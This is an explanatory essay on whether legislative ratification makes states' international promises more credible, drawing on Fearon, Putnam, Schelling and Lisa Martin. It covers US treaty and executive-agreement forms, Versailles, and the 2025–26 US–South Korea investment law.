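# Does ratification make a country's promises more credible? Legislatures, separation of powers and international commitments

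## How one government can believe another's promise

In international relations, a credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect a government to keep even when breaking it becomes tempting. Governments need such promises to trade, share rivers and limit weapons, and over the centuries they have developed laws and ceremonies for making them. The best known is ratification, the approval that binds a state to an agreement. In many countries, ratification comes only after a legislature has voted. A signature alone can't guarantee that a government will keep its promise, and scholars disagree about whether the legislature's vote makes the promise easier to believe.

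### The commitment problem

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to deploy a new missile. If neither deploys, both save money and neither feels less safe, so each gets 3 points. If both deploy, they have spent money for no advantage, and each gets 1. If only one deploys, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Both governments prefer restraint to a race, so both have reason to sign an agreement not to deploy. Yet each gains a point by deploying whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival complies and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. No court can force either state to comply, and signing doesn't change the payoffs, so the agreement can fail even though both governments wanted it.

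Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. He argued that some settlements are out of reach because at least one state would have an incentive to break the terms, and because international politics is anarchic, in the sense that no authority exists to police agreements. For example, a rising power might offer concessions, now and in the future, to a declining neighbor that might otherwise attack. Even if the offer is sincere, the neighbor has to ask what will hold the rising power to it in twenty years, when it is strong. Powell (2006) likewise emphasizes that states may have reasons to renege and, at the same time, be unable to bind themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, extends Fearon's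 argument to the race for superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Repeated dealings make promises between rivals somewhat more credible, because each side can answer cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation. But as Cowhey (1993) points out in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, this works only if each side can judge afterwards whether the other acted in good faith, and governments often cannot agree on what counts as a breach.

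Domestic politics can also help by changing the payoffs. Suppose a leader who is the first to break the missile limit loses 2 points at home, perhaps because the legislature withholds the money or voters object. Cheating on a compliant rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from keeping the bargain. But a leader who deploys in response to the rival's cheating would probably avoid this penalty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main statement of the international rules on agreements between states, entitles one side of a two-party treaty to suspend or end it after a serious breach by the other. So if each government expects the other to cheat, both still deploy. Foreigners must also be able to see the domestic penalty, and Cowhey notes that the secrecy of Soviet politics was a standing problem for Moscow's credibility on arms control.

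### Three doubts

A government weighing another's offer may doubt three separate things.

A government may doubt that its partner will win approval for the deal at home. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the United States did not ratify it until 1988. A maritime boundary agreement with Cuba went to the Senate in 1978 and did not receive final approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), successive administrations have kept it in effect provisionally through a series of two-year executive agreements.

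A government may doubt that another country's present leader will keep a deal. Leaders know their own intentions better than foreigners do, and Fearon stresses that they often have reason to misrepresent them. Theorists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions with drawbacks that only a government that means to keep its word would accept.

A government may also doubt that the other country's next leader will keep the promise, even if the leader who signed it was sincere. Whether the promise lasts depends on how much the successor would lose by leaving the agreement and whose permission the successor would need to leave.

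The same procedure can ease one of these doubts and worsen another. A legislative vote that is hard to win makes approval less certain until it is held. Once the vote succeeds, the doubt about approval is mostly gone, and ratification can add further credibility only through its effect on the present leader or on successors.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

An agreement passes through several stages, and everyday speech tends to blur them.

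The executive generally negotiates a treaty before it is ratified. The US Constitution gives the president power to make treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, and George Washington at first took the word "advice" literally. In August 1789 he went in person to consult the senators about treaties with the Southern Indians. Observers reported that he found the visit so frustrating that he vowed never to return for such a discussion. Presidents since have generally negotiated treaties before consulting the Senate.

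The next step is signature, which for major agreements usually fixes the text and shows that the state is willing to continue, but does not yet bind it. Under the Vienna Convention, though, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Many routine two-party agreements skip the later steps and bind on signature.

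Domestic approval comes next, under the country's own law. The US Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. The Senate can also ask for changes to the text, which take effect only if the foreign partner accepts them. A partner therefore cannot count on the signed text being final. In 1795, for example, the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade in the British West Indies, and Britain agreed.

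Ratification proper is an international act. The government consents to be bound when it exchanges a formal document with its partner or deposits one with an agreed custodian. In American law, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents, though newspapers often write that the Senate has ratified it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval between signing and ratifying is meant to give states time to seek approval at home and pass the laws they will need.

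A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force. The parties may set a date for this or require a certain number of ratifications first. Negotiators finished the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not take effect until January 1980. The United States has never ratified it, although American courts and administrations generally treat it as a guide to the customary law that binds all countries.

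After ratification, a country may still need to pass a law to carry out the treaty. American lawyers call a treaty provision self-executing if courts can apply it directly. A provision that is not self-executing binds the United States internationally, but courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute. The Vienna Convention bars a state from citing its own law to excuse a failure to carry out a treaty, so a country can be obliged to do something its officials have no domestic power to do. Even after ratification, a foreign government may therefore be unsure whether legislators will approve the necessary law in a second vote.

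Finally, a state may withdraw from a treaty on the terms written into it, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal provision, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Domestic law determines who may give notice on the state's behalf, and in the United States that question is contested.

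### Two meanings of "treaty"

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation," so a document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty in this sense, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not, because its signatories did not mean to create obligations. American law uses the word much more narrowly, for an agreement that has gone through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. The American Law Institute's draft restatement of foreign relations law, which The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments* reproduces, treats the difference between an Article II treaty and a binding executive agreement as purely internal. Both have the same status under international law.

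The United States thus has four main vehicles, or legal forms, in which to make a promise.

| Vehicle | Who approves | Majority | Binding in international law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Senate, then the president ratifies | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | House and Senate, by ordinary law, before or after negotiation | Simple majority in each house | Yes |
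| Sole executive agreement | President alone, within the president's constitutional powers | No vote | Yes |
| Nonbinding pledge | President or other officials | No vote | No, though it may carry political and moral weight |

The North American Free Trade Agreement was a congressional-executive agreement, and so was the first postal convention with Britain, which Congress had authorized in 1792. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War rested on the president's powers alone. The 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 countries made promises about borders and human rights, were nonbinding. Presidents can also make executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty. These are less common, and their legal force comes from the Senate's consent to that treaty.

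Whether an agreement is binding or only a pledge depends mostly on what the parties intended. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the State Department's lawyers also consider how specific the text is. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", for example, is too vague to be binding.

Article II treaties, the form of international agreement that the Constitution describes, have become rare relative to executive agreements. In the Constitution's first fifty years, by a count that the draft restatement cites, the United States concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements. Congress had usually been involved in the executive agreements, if sometimes only by granting a general permission years earlier.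 In one study of agreements from 1946 to 1972, 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute and only 5.5 percent solely on executive authority.

### Divided power and its two reputations

Separation of powers divides the authority to govern among bodies that do not answer to one another, such as the American president, Congress and courts. Comparing countries this way is difficult, because a prime minister who depends on three coalition partners may be more constrained than a president whose party controls the whole government. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) offers a common measure based on the veto player, a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. Veto players can be created by the constitution, like the president, House and Senate in the United States, or by politics, like the parties in a European coalition. Tsebelis counts many in Italy and the United States but only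 one each in Britain and Greece. Large policy changes become harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

A party-state is a state whose ruling party controls the government, legislature and courts. China is the leading current example. Its legislature has formal powers over treaties, but requiring its vote adds a veto player only if its members could vote no. Cowhey argues that divided power should work much the same way in a nondemocracy, though outsiders may struggle to see where power is divided.

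Divided power can seem to make a country an unreliable partner, because its leader can sign a deal that its legislature then rejects, or a reliable one, because a promise that needed many consents is hard to undo. Cowhey makes the case for reliability in the United States after 1945. Once the country had written its multilateral commitments into laws and treaties, a major reversal required a change in both the party holding the presidency and the majority party in Congress. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a similar disagreement among economists, some of whom fear a government's ability to change course while others worry that it will be unable to adjust when it must.

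Tsebelis's theory suggests how both intuitions could be right. Veto players make the status quo harder to change, whatever it is. In Tsebelis's example, having many of them keeps budget deficits high in Italy, which has a history of high deficits, and low in Switzerland, which has a history of low ones. Before a legislature approves an international agreement, the status quo is having no agreement, and each veto player can block the deal. After approval, the agreement may become the status quo, and the same veto players can block attempts to scrap it.

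Ratification makes an agreement harder to leave only if leaving requires the same consents as joining. American presidents often assert the authority to withdraw from executive agreements on their own, and where they succeed, Congress has a say only in joining. This is a weakness in Cowhey's argument, which allows that a treaty can wither if Congress merely acquiesces, since Congress may acquiesce by staying silent. Policy can also be stable in a country with a single veto player. Tsebelis claims only that it *may* be unstable. A ruling party that remains content with an agreement can keep it for decades, though the country's partners have to judge how long the party will remain content.

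## Ratification as a hurdle: two-level games

A foreign government's first doubt is whether its partner can win approval for a deal at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, set out what is still the standard way of thinking about this problem. He describes international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, party figures, officials and interest groups. A move that makes sense at one table, such as conceding territory or raising energy prices, may be ruinous at the other.

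### Two tables and the win-set

Putnam divides the process into two stages. At Level I, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide separately whether to accept it. In practice the stages overlap, because negotiators consult people at home in advance and drop proposals they expect to fail.

Putnam calls the Level II decision ratification, but he uses the word much more broadly than lawyers do. It covers any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect. If a debtor government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and labor unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even though nobody held a vote. Ratification does not have to be democratic either. In 1930, for example, the prevailing reading of the Meiji Constitution gave the Japanese military a special role in approving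 the London Naval Treaty, which limited the major powers' warships.

The theory's central idea is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary domestic approval in a yes-or-no vote. Both countries have to approve the same text, so a deal is possible only where their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements about the islands, but domestic opposition in one country or the other defeated each one.

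A stricter approval rule shrinks a win-set. So does a low cost of failure, because constituents who would lose little without a deal can afford to be choosy. Strong discipline in the governing party enlarges it. Leaders can also buy support, as Jimmy Carter's White House did when it offered public works projects and other inducements to help win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaty. (The price of such votes may itself tell foreigners something about a leader's intentions, which is the starting point of Lisa Martin's theory.)

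### Unwilling or unable

A government defects voluntarily when it deploys a banned missile because it benefits from cheating. Putnam contrasts this with involuntary defection, in which a leader fails to keep a promise because they cannot get domestic approval. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not agree. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, likewise could not keep a promise about textiles that he had made to Richard Nixon.

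The difference matters because a threat to a leader's reputation may deter cheating but can't supply missing votes. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, which inspired Putnam's theory, the participants worried less about being cheated than about whether Carter could deliver. Carter had promised to free domestic oil prices from government control, and his energy program was stuck in Congress. He kept the promise, even though West Germany and Japan had enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months earlier and he could have reneged.

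Outsiders often struggle to tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection. A leader who no longer wants a deal has good reason to blame the legislature. Putnam adds that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics.

Involuntary defection also depends on somebody misjudging the votes, because negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would not sign a deal that was going to fail. Iida (1993) formalized this point in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* and found that the need for approval does not make ratification difficult when information about domestic politics is complete, but that negotiators cannot count on success when it is incomplete.

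A partner will want compensation for that risk. Suppose it values a deal at 100 points but sees only a 70 percent chance of approval. Ignoring any losses from a failed attempt, the other side's signature is worth about 70 points to the partner, which will ask for better terms to make up the difference. Putnam notes that the partner may even exaggerate its doubts to get them.

### The advantage of a small win-set

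A small win-set can be a handicap, but it can also get a country better terms. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the bet is irrevocable and the seller can see it, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

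Schelling argues that a legislature can strengthen a president's bargaining position. If a law limits what American negotiators may offer, and Congress plainly won't meet in time to change it, foreign governments can see that pressing for more is pointless. He also warns that the other side may be unable to concede enough, and the talks may collapse. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. Putnam points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't make this excuse as convincingly.

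A simple example shows both effects. Suppose the hundred US senators are numbered from 1 to 100, and each accepts any American concession up to the size of his or her own number. Senator 10 accepts a concession of 10 but not 11. A concession of 50 then wins 51 votes, from senators 50 to 100, and a concession of 34 wins 67 votes.

| Votes required | Largest concession that passes | Possible deals if the partner needs at least 40 | Possible deals if the partner needs at least 20 |
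|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 40 to 50 | 20 to 50 |
| 67 | 34 | None | 20 to 34 |
| 100 | 1 | None | None |

If the partner needs at least 40, the two-thirds rule blocks a deal that a majority of senators would have accepted. If it needs only 20, the rule lets the United States concede less. For instance, if the two sides split the difference between their limits, the United States would concede 35 under a majority rule but only 27 under a two-thirds rule. A unanimity rule would prevent a deal in either case. In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, Haller and Holden (1997) show more generally that a supermajority rule can win a group a larger share of the gains, at the risk that a minority will reject a deal that benefits the group.

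In this example everyone knows each senator's limit, so a president facing the two-thirds rule would never sign a deal at 40, and the talks would end. Suppose instead that the president signs at 34, and an unforeseen event then lowers every senator's limit by 5. Only senators 39 to 100 still accept the deal. Their 62 votes are enough for a majority but not for two-thirds, so the president has defected involuntarily.

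The example also assumes that every senator dislikes concessions and that they differ only over how many to tolerate. Real legislators may want different things, and Putnam shows that this sometimes makes agreement easier. Suppose 45 percent of voters would accept only deal A, another 45 percent would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each deal can win 55 percent against no deal, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the foreigners prefer. If 90 percent would accept only A, the country is more united, but its negotiator has less room to compromise.

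### When the advantage appears

The Schelling conjecture is the claim that domestic constraints help a negotiator. Later theorists found that this is true only under certain conditions.

One condition is that the legislature must not be too hard to please. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, modeled an executive who negotiates a trade agreement that a more protectionist legislature must approve. The executive could win concessions from the foreign country by pointing to the legislature, but only if the legislature was not too protectionist. They then added an election, which left the executive unsure what the legislature would want. Under that uncertainty, deeper divisions between the two branches made failed ratification more likely and reduced the executive's influence over the foreign country.

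The partner may have a legislature too. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) finds that a negotiator facing a high hurdle at home still does well against one whose hurdle is low or medium. But when information is incomplete, the result can reverse. Delay can also leave both sides worse off than if neither had needed approval.

These models mostly assume that legislators vote for a deal if they prefer it to the status quo. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys instead lets them reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Even when they prefer every possible deal to the status quo, so that the win-set excludes nothing, the need for their approval usually helps the negotiator whose offers they like more, and it helps most when they are patient. There are exceptions when the negotiators are impatient and the gains are hard to divide. In one of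 Humphreys's numerical examples, requiring ratification reduces the two negotiators' payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

These arguments are theoretical, and evidence from real negotiations is harder to interpret. A study co-written by the political scientist Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power its unusual institutions give its negotiators. The case is suggestive, but the European Union is also one of the world's largest markets, which would give its negotiators leverage under any approval rule.

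The bargaining advantage and the partner's doubt both depend on a real chance that the legislature will reject the deal. A skilled negotiator therefore tries to persuade the other side that the deal on the table is sure to pass and that one slightly more generous to that side would fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to West Germany on a personal mission. Byrd's visit and Carter's own talks with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt helped convince Schmidt that immediate decontrol of oil prices was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 could be done.

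### Versailles

The most famous failure of American ratification is the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement with Germany after the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate it in 1919, but the Senate never approved it. An obvious explanation would be that Wilson had signed a deal outside the American win-set.

Putnam's explanation is different. Drawing on the historian Thomas Bailey, he estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the Senate, and of the public, favored the treaty if the United States attached certain reservations to its consent. Britain and France would have accepted those reservations, but Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." If the estimate is right, Wilson refused a version of the treaty that could have cleared the two-thirds hurdle with votes to spare.

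The simplest form of the theory, in which negotiators look only for a deal their constituents will accept, can't account for this. Putnam adds that a chief negotiator holds a personal veto, so the range of possible deals may be much narrower than the overlap between the win-sets. Versailles also shows that a defection can be hard to classify. Wilson signed the treaty but the United States never ratified it, and the European allies could reasonably have blamed either the president or the Senate.

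Some senators may have been bargaining as well. Putnam suggests that Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Republican opposition, might have had reason to reject even a tolerable treaty if he expected the allies to accept one he preferred. Humphreys later modeled this behavior. Still, Putnam used Versailles to develop his theory, so the case is better as an illustration than as a test.

### South Korea's investment law

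South Korea's recent trade deal with the United States is a fairer test because it came decades after the theory. According to Asia Business Daily, the two governments reached an agreement on July 30, 2025, and settled specific terms on October 29. South Korea would invest $350 billion in the United States, which would charge a 15 percent tariff on Korean goods. Only South Korea faced a legislative hurdle. Boak and Kim (2026) reported in *Trump threatens to hike tariffs on South Korea* that Seoul needed its National Assembly to approve the framework, while President Donald Trump had imposed the tariffs by declaring an economic emergency and bypassing Congress.

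The floor leader of South Korea's ruling Democratic Party introduced the necessary bill on November 26. A ruling-party lawmaker quoted in Financial News (2026) attributed the bill's delay to tax bills in December and confirmation hearings in January.

On January 26, 2026, Trump announced he was raising the tariff to 25 percent because the Assembly had not enacted the deal. In a post quoted in S&P Global's *Trump raises South Korea tariffs over stalled trade deal* (2026), he acknowledged that this was the legislature's "prerogative". But he also wrote that the legislature was "not living up to its Deal", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Vows to Raise Tariffs to 25% on South Korean Goods* (2026). The Korean lawmaker said American officials had made no working-level complaint about the delay.

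South Korea's industry minister flew to Washington to give assurances that the country did not mean to stall. Reuters, which described Trump's announcement as a threat, reported that the two main parties agreed on February 4 to set up a special committee and finish the bill by March 9 (*South Korea parliament to finalise bill on US investment fund*, 2026).

Then the US Supreme Court ruled Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs illegal. Putnam's theory implies that this should have made approval harder, because Koreans now seemed to have less to lose if the deal failed. Opinion moved somewhat in that direction. Asia Business Daily's *Special Act on U.S. Investment Fails to Reach Assembly Floor* describes a debate in which some academics wanted South Korea to keep its options open, while business groups urged a quick vote. The business groups prevailed, and on March 12 the Assembly passed the law by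 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, as JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026) reports.

The lopsided vote suggests that the Assembly had been slow rather than hostile. Washington nevertheless treated the delay as a failure to perform, which supports Putnam's point about how badly governments read one another's politics. There is little sign that the hurdle strengthened South Korea's bargaining position, because the terms were already settled. Trump responded to the delay by threatening tariffs that would make failure more expensive, which in Putnam's scheme enlarges the other side's win-set. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU* (2026) credits the threat with bringing both parties behind the bill, though the ruling party might well have passed it later without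 the threat.

The formal route kept causing delays after the vote. By late August South Korea had not announced any investments, while Japan, which had handled a similar pledge more informally, had announced several. South Korea chose its first project, a gas-fired power plant in Texas, in September. By early October it had paid in the first $2.4 billion, according to *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026).

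The need for the National Assembly's approval lowered Washington's confidence in the deal until the Assembly voted for it on March 12. But the vote did not determine what the United States would do, and American pressure on South Korea continued. Trump had blamed the Assembly in January for failing to act, and after the vote he had to find other grounds. By October the United States had imposed a 12.5 percent duty on some Korean goods over concerns about forced labor, and was investigating South Korea and other economies for industrial overcapacity. Trump was also threatening to double tariffs unless Seoul joined a gas project in Alaska.

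## Ratification as a costly signal: Lisa Martin's argument

Once a legislature has approved an agreement, a foreign partner can look at what the leader did to win the vote. A president who gave up months of Senate time and traded favors for votes presumably wanted the agreement, since a president who planned to abandon it would have had little reason to do so. The political scientist Lisa Martin developed this idea into a theory of why legislatures can make a country's promises more credible.

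### Sinking costs and tying hands

The theory draws on a distinction in Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) between two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they pay something up front, such as the expense of mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they create a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger at a broken promise.

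A leader bears a sunk cost whether or not they keep the promise, so it doesn't make cheating less attractive later. It is informative only because a leader who cared less about the agreement would not have accepted the cost. Tying hands reduces the gain from cheating, as the 2-point domestic penalty did in the missile example. Losing 2 points before signing would have left that gain unchanged.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Reiter (2025), however, argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that leaders avoid tying their hands and prefer commitments that leave them some flexibility. In experimental work, Quek found in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that both kinds of cost could improve credibility when the costs were high.

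The effort that goes into winning a ratification vote is sunk, and the public record of the vote may also make a later breach more embarrassing. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, studied military mobilization, which also has two effects, since it costs money and improves a state's chances in a war. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible. So Fearon's finding that leaders never bluff may not hold for treaties.

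### Legislatures and implementation

Martin's book *Democratic Commitments* (2000) was more about information than about costly signals. Its first premise is that legislatures affect whether a country carries out its agreements, even those they had no part in negotiating. Agreements often need money or changes in the law, which in a democracy usually have to come from the legislature. A president who keeps Congress out of the talks may only postpone its influence until the foreign partner is already relying on the deal.

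The second premise is that when legislators have a regular, organized role, which Martin calls institutionalized participation, outsiders can see in advance what the country is likely to carry out. Legislators raise objections before the deal is final, and the executive can drop terms they would refuse to fund. The third premise is that partners who can see this will trust the country's promises and cooperate with it more. Martin therefore treats relations between the two branches as an exchange that can benefit both. The executive gives up some control over the terms and in return can make a more believable promise.

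The argument also requires that executives cannot avoid legislative influence by choosing a different legal form for an agreement. If they could, a legislature's involvement would reveal little, because presidents would bring in Congress only when it was sure to agree.

In *Democratic Commitments*, a review of the book, Alm and Burkhart describe Martin's findings in each of her cases. She concluded from statistics on American treaties and executive agreements that presidents do not manage to evade Congress by changing the form of an agreement. Presidents in their first year found it harder to conclude agreements. Executive agreements were more common where there was another way to enforce the bargain, such as military sanctions.

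Martin's study of economic sanctions found that conflict between the branches led Congress to give itself a more formal role. In her account, this made American commitments to sanctions more credible and brought more cooperation from other countries. A government that joins in sanctions gives up trade, so it will want some assurance that the United States won't quietly lift its own. Martin also examined the longer history of American food aid to countries such as Egypt and India. Attempts to use the aid in ways that required long-term commitments generally failed without congressional support.

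Martin's last cases were parliamentary systems. She found that European Union members whose parliaments took an early and active part in negotiations had a much better record of implementing what they had agreed. Denmark was her main example.

The food aid history is the most direct evidence for the first premise, since an executive can't easily promise aid that the legislature must fund each year. The Danish case is more ambiguous. Denmark might implement European rules well because it has an efficient civil service, and it might have an active parliament for unrelated reasons. But Martin also found that legislatures demand a formal role when they disagree with the executive. If so, parliaments tend to be most involved where trouble is most likely, which makes a good record of implementation in those cases more impressive. Alm and Burkhart admired the historical chapters but noted that Martin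 relied largely on data collected by other researchers.

### A price for joining

In *International Institutions* (2010), the draft of an article she published in 2017, Martin examines the price of joining an institution such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). She models a state's decision whether to join but does not deal with ratification, mentioning the "approval of commitments" only at the end, as a promising extension. Her model can be applied to ratification by treating the cost of winning a Senate vote as the price of joining, but she did not work out that application there.

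The model has two players, a state and a potential partner. The state knows whether it is reliable or unreliable, but the partner doesn't. First the state decides whether to join the institution. Then the partner decides whether to cooperate, and if it does, the state either cooperates in return or reneges. If the partner refuses, both get nothing from the relationship.

A state that reneges on a cooperative partner gains *a*, minus a penalty *c* if it has joined the institution. Cooperation is worth *b_r* to a reliable state and a smaller amount, *b_u*, to an unreliable one. The partner gains *b_b* if both cooperate and loses *d* if the state reneges. Martin assumes that *a* is larger than *b_r*, so even a reliable state would renege without a penalty. She concentrates on institutions whose penalties are large enough to stop reliable states from reneging but too small to stop unreliable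 ones.

Suppose *a* = 10, *c* = 5, *b_r* = 6, *b_u* = 2, *b_b* = 4 and *d* = 6. A member that reneges gets 10 − 5 = 5. A reliable state gets 6 from cooperating, so it cooperates, while an unreliable state would get only 2, so it reneges. If joining is free, both types join and the partner learns nothing from it. The partner will cooperate only if the chance that the state is reliable exceeds *d*/(*b_b* + *d*) = 6/10.

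Now suppose that joining lowers the state's payoff by *z*, which it cannot recover. A reliable state that wins the partner's cooperation gets 6 − *z*, and an unreliable one gets 5 − *z*. If *z* is between 5 and 6, only the reliable state gains from joining, so the partner can trust any state that joins. In general, the signal separates the two types when *z* lies between *a* − *c* and *b_r*.

| Price of joining (*z*) | Half of states are reliable | 70 percent of states are reliable |
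|---|---|---|
| 0 | All states join, but the partner refuses to cooperate | All states join, the partner cooperates, and the unreliable ones renege |
| 2 | All reliable states and two-thirds of unreliable ones join, and the partner cooperates 40 percent of the time | All states join, the partner cooperates, and the unreliable ones renege |
| 5.5 | Only reliable states join, and the partner cooperates | Only reliable states join, and the partner cooperates |
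| 7 | No state joins | No state joins |

Sending the signal lowers a reliable state's own payoff. When 70 percent of states are reliable and joining takes nothing from a state's payoff, a reliable state gets 6 and the partner gets an average of 1 (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6). If joining takes away 5.5, the partner's average rises to 2.8 because nobody betrays it, but the reliable state keeps only 0.5. So a government that others already trust has good reason to avoid such a procedure. If only half of states are reliable, the partner would refuse to cooperate without the signal, so the reliable state is better off sending it and keeping 0.5.

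A larger penalty can make the signal unnecessary. If *c* is 9, reneging yields only 1, and even an unreliable state prefers the 2 it gets from cooperating. The partner can then cooperate with any member, and joining can be free. A smaller increase, to 7, also helps because any price between 3 and 6 then separates the types. Tying hands therefore makes it easier to find a sunk cost that works.

Martin thinks institutions rarely have such strong penalties. She cites a finding that states break their alliance commitments about 25 percent of the time when war comes. Governments may also avoid strong penalties because a member in difficulty might leave the institution if complying and being punished for cheating would both hurt it too much.

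The model has some support outside ratification. Martin and the political scientist Page Fortna applied a version of it to 64 cases from civil wars between 1989 and 1997. A government that admits peacekeepers lets foreign troops watch what it does, and a government planning to resume the war would be less willing to allow that. As the model predicted, peacekeeping was more likely relative to continued fighting after longer wars, when peace was presumably worth more to the government.

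The WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, fit Martin's argument less closely. Mexico negotiated terms for joining in 1979 but decided not to join. When it negotiated again in 1985, existing members, led by the United States, demanded far longer and more precise commitments to lower trade barriers. Martin reads such demands as an attempt to screen out countries that might renege. They could also be hard bargaining by countries that wanted access to Mexico's market.

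Trade negotiators can adjust how much they demand of each applicant, as Martin's model suggests they should, but nobody adjusts the difficulty of Senate approval to sort reliable presidents from unreliable ones. The two-thirds rule is fixed, and the effort needed to meet it changes with each election. In the numerical example, that effort has to fall within a range only one point wide to separate the two.

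Foreign investors seem to treat ratification as meaningful. Martin cites research by Yoram Haftel on bilateral investment treaties, which developing countries sign in the hope of attracting foreign capital. Haftel found that investment responded to treaties that both countries had ratified but not to those they had only signed, and took this as evidence that the treaties work more by commitment than by signaling. But if ratification is the costly signal, a signaling theory would also predict this result.

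### Why presidents choose the Senate

American presidents can often avoid a two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement, so it is puzzling that they ever seek one. In *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* (2002), Setear proposed that they accept the risk of delay, amendment and defeat to send other nations a costly signal of American commitment. He argued that this explains why arms control agreements usually go to the Senate as treaties while trade agreements go to both houses as ordinary legislation.

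The main rival explanation is the evasion hypothesis, associated with the political scientist Lawrence Margolis, that presidents use executive agreements when they expect difficulty getting a treaty through the Senate. If that were true, the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement would reflect the party balance in Washington and reveal very little to foreigners about the president's intentions.

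In *The President and International Commitments* (2003), which became a journal article in 2005, Martin compared the two explanations using a large dataset of agreements that the United States made between 1980 and 1999, and she concluded in favor of signaling. Her signaling model predicts that the most valuable agreements will be treaties, because a president will accept the difficulty of ratification only for a large benefit. In the numerical example, a reliable state gives up 5.5 to gain cooperation worth 6 but would not do so for cooperation worth 3. Purely domestic explanations suggest that presidents in a stronger position at home should be more likely to use treaties, but the signaling model implies that they should not.

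Later research also counts against simple evasion. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, found that presidents with more support in Congress were less likely to send treaties to the Senate. They argue that Senate time is scarce, and a president with a friendly Congress has more to gain by spending it on other business. This explanation does not require signaling either. It suggests that part of what a president gives up for a treaty is the domestic legislation the Senate could have passed instead, which a foreign government may find hard to estimate.

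Hathaway, in *Treaties' End*, gives a different explanation for the pattern. She examined 375 Article II treaties and 2,744 congressional-executive agreements from 1980 to 2000, using a database Martin had shared with her. She left out agreements that obviously rested on the president's authority alone. She found that the choice between the two forms was closely related to the subject in some fields and hardly at all in others.

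| Subject | Article II treaties | Congressional-executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Extradition and criminal assistance | 103 | None on extradition |
| Taxation | 73 | None found |
| Investment | 43 | 77 |
| Fisheries (treaties include wildlife) | 25 | 30 |
| Maritime matters | 15 | 25 |
| Postal matters | 0 | 204 |
| Defense | 0 | 358 |

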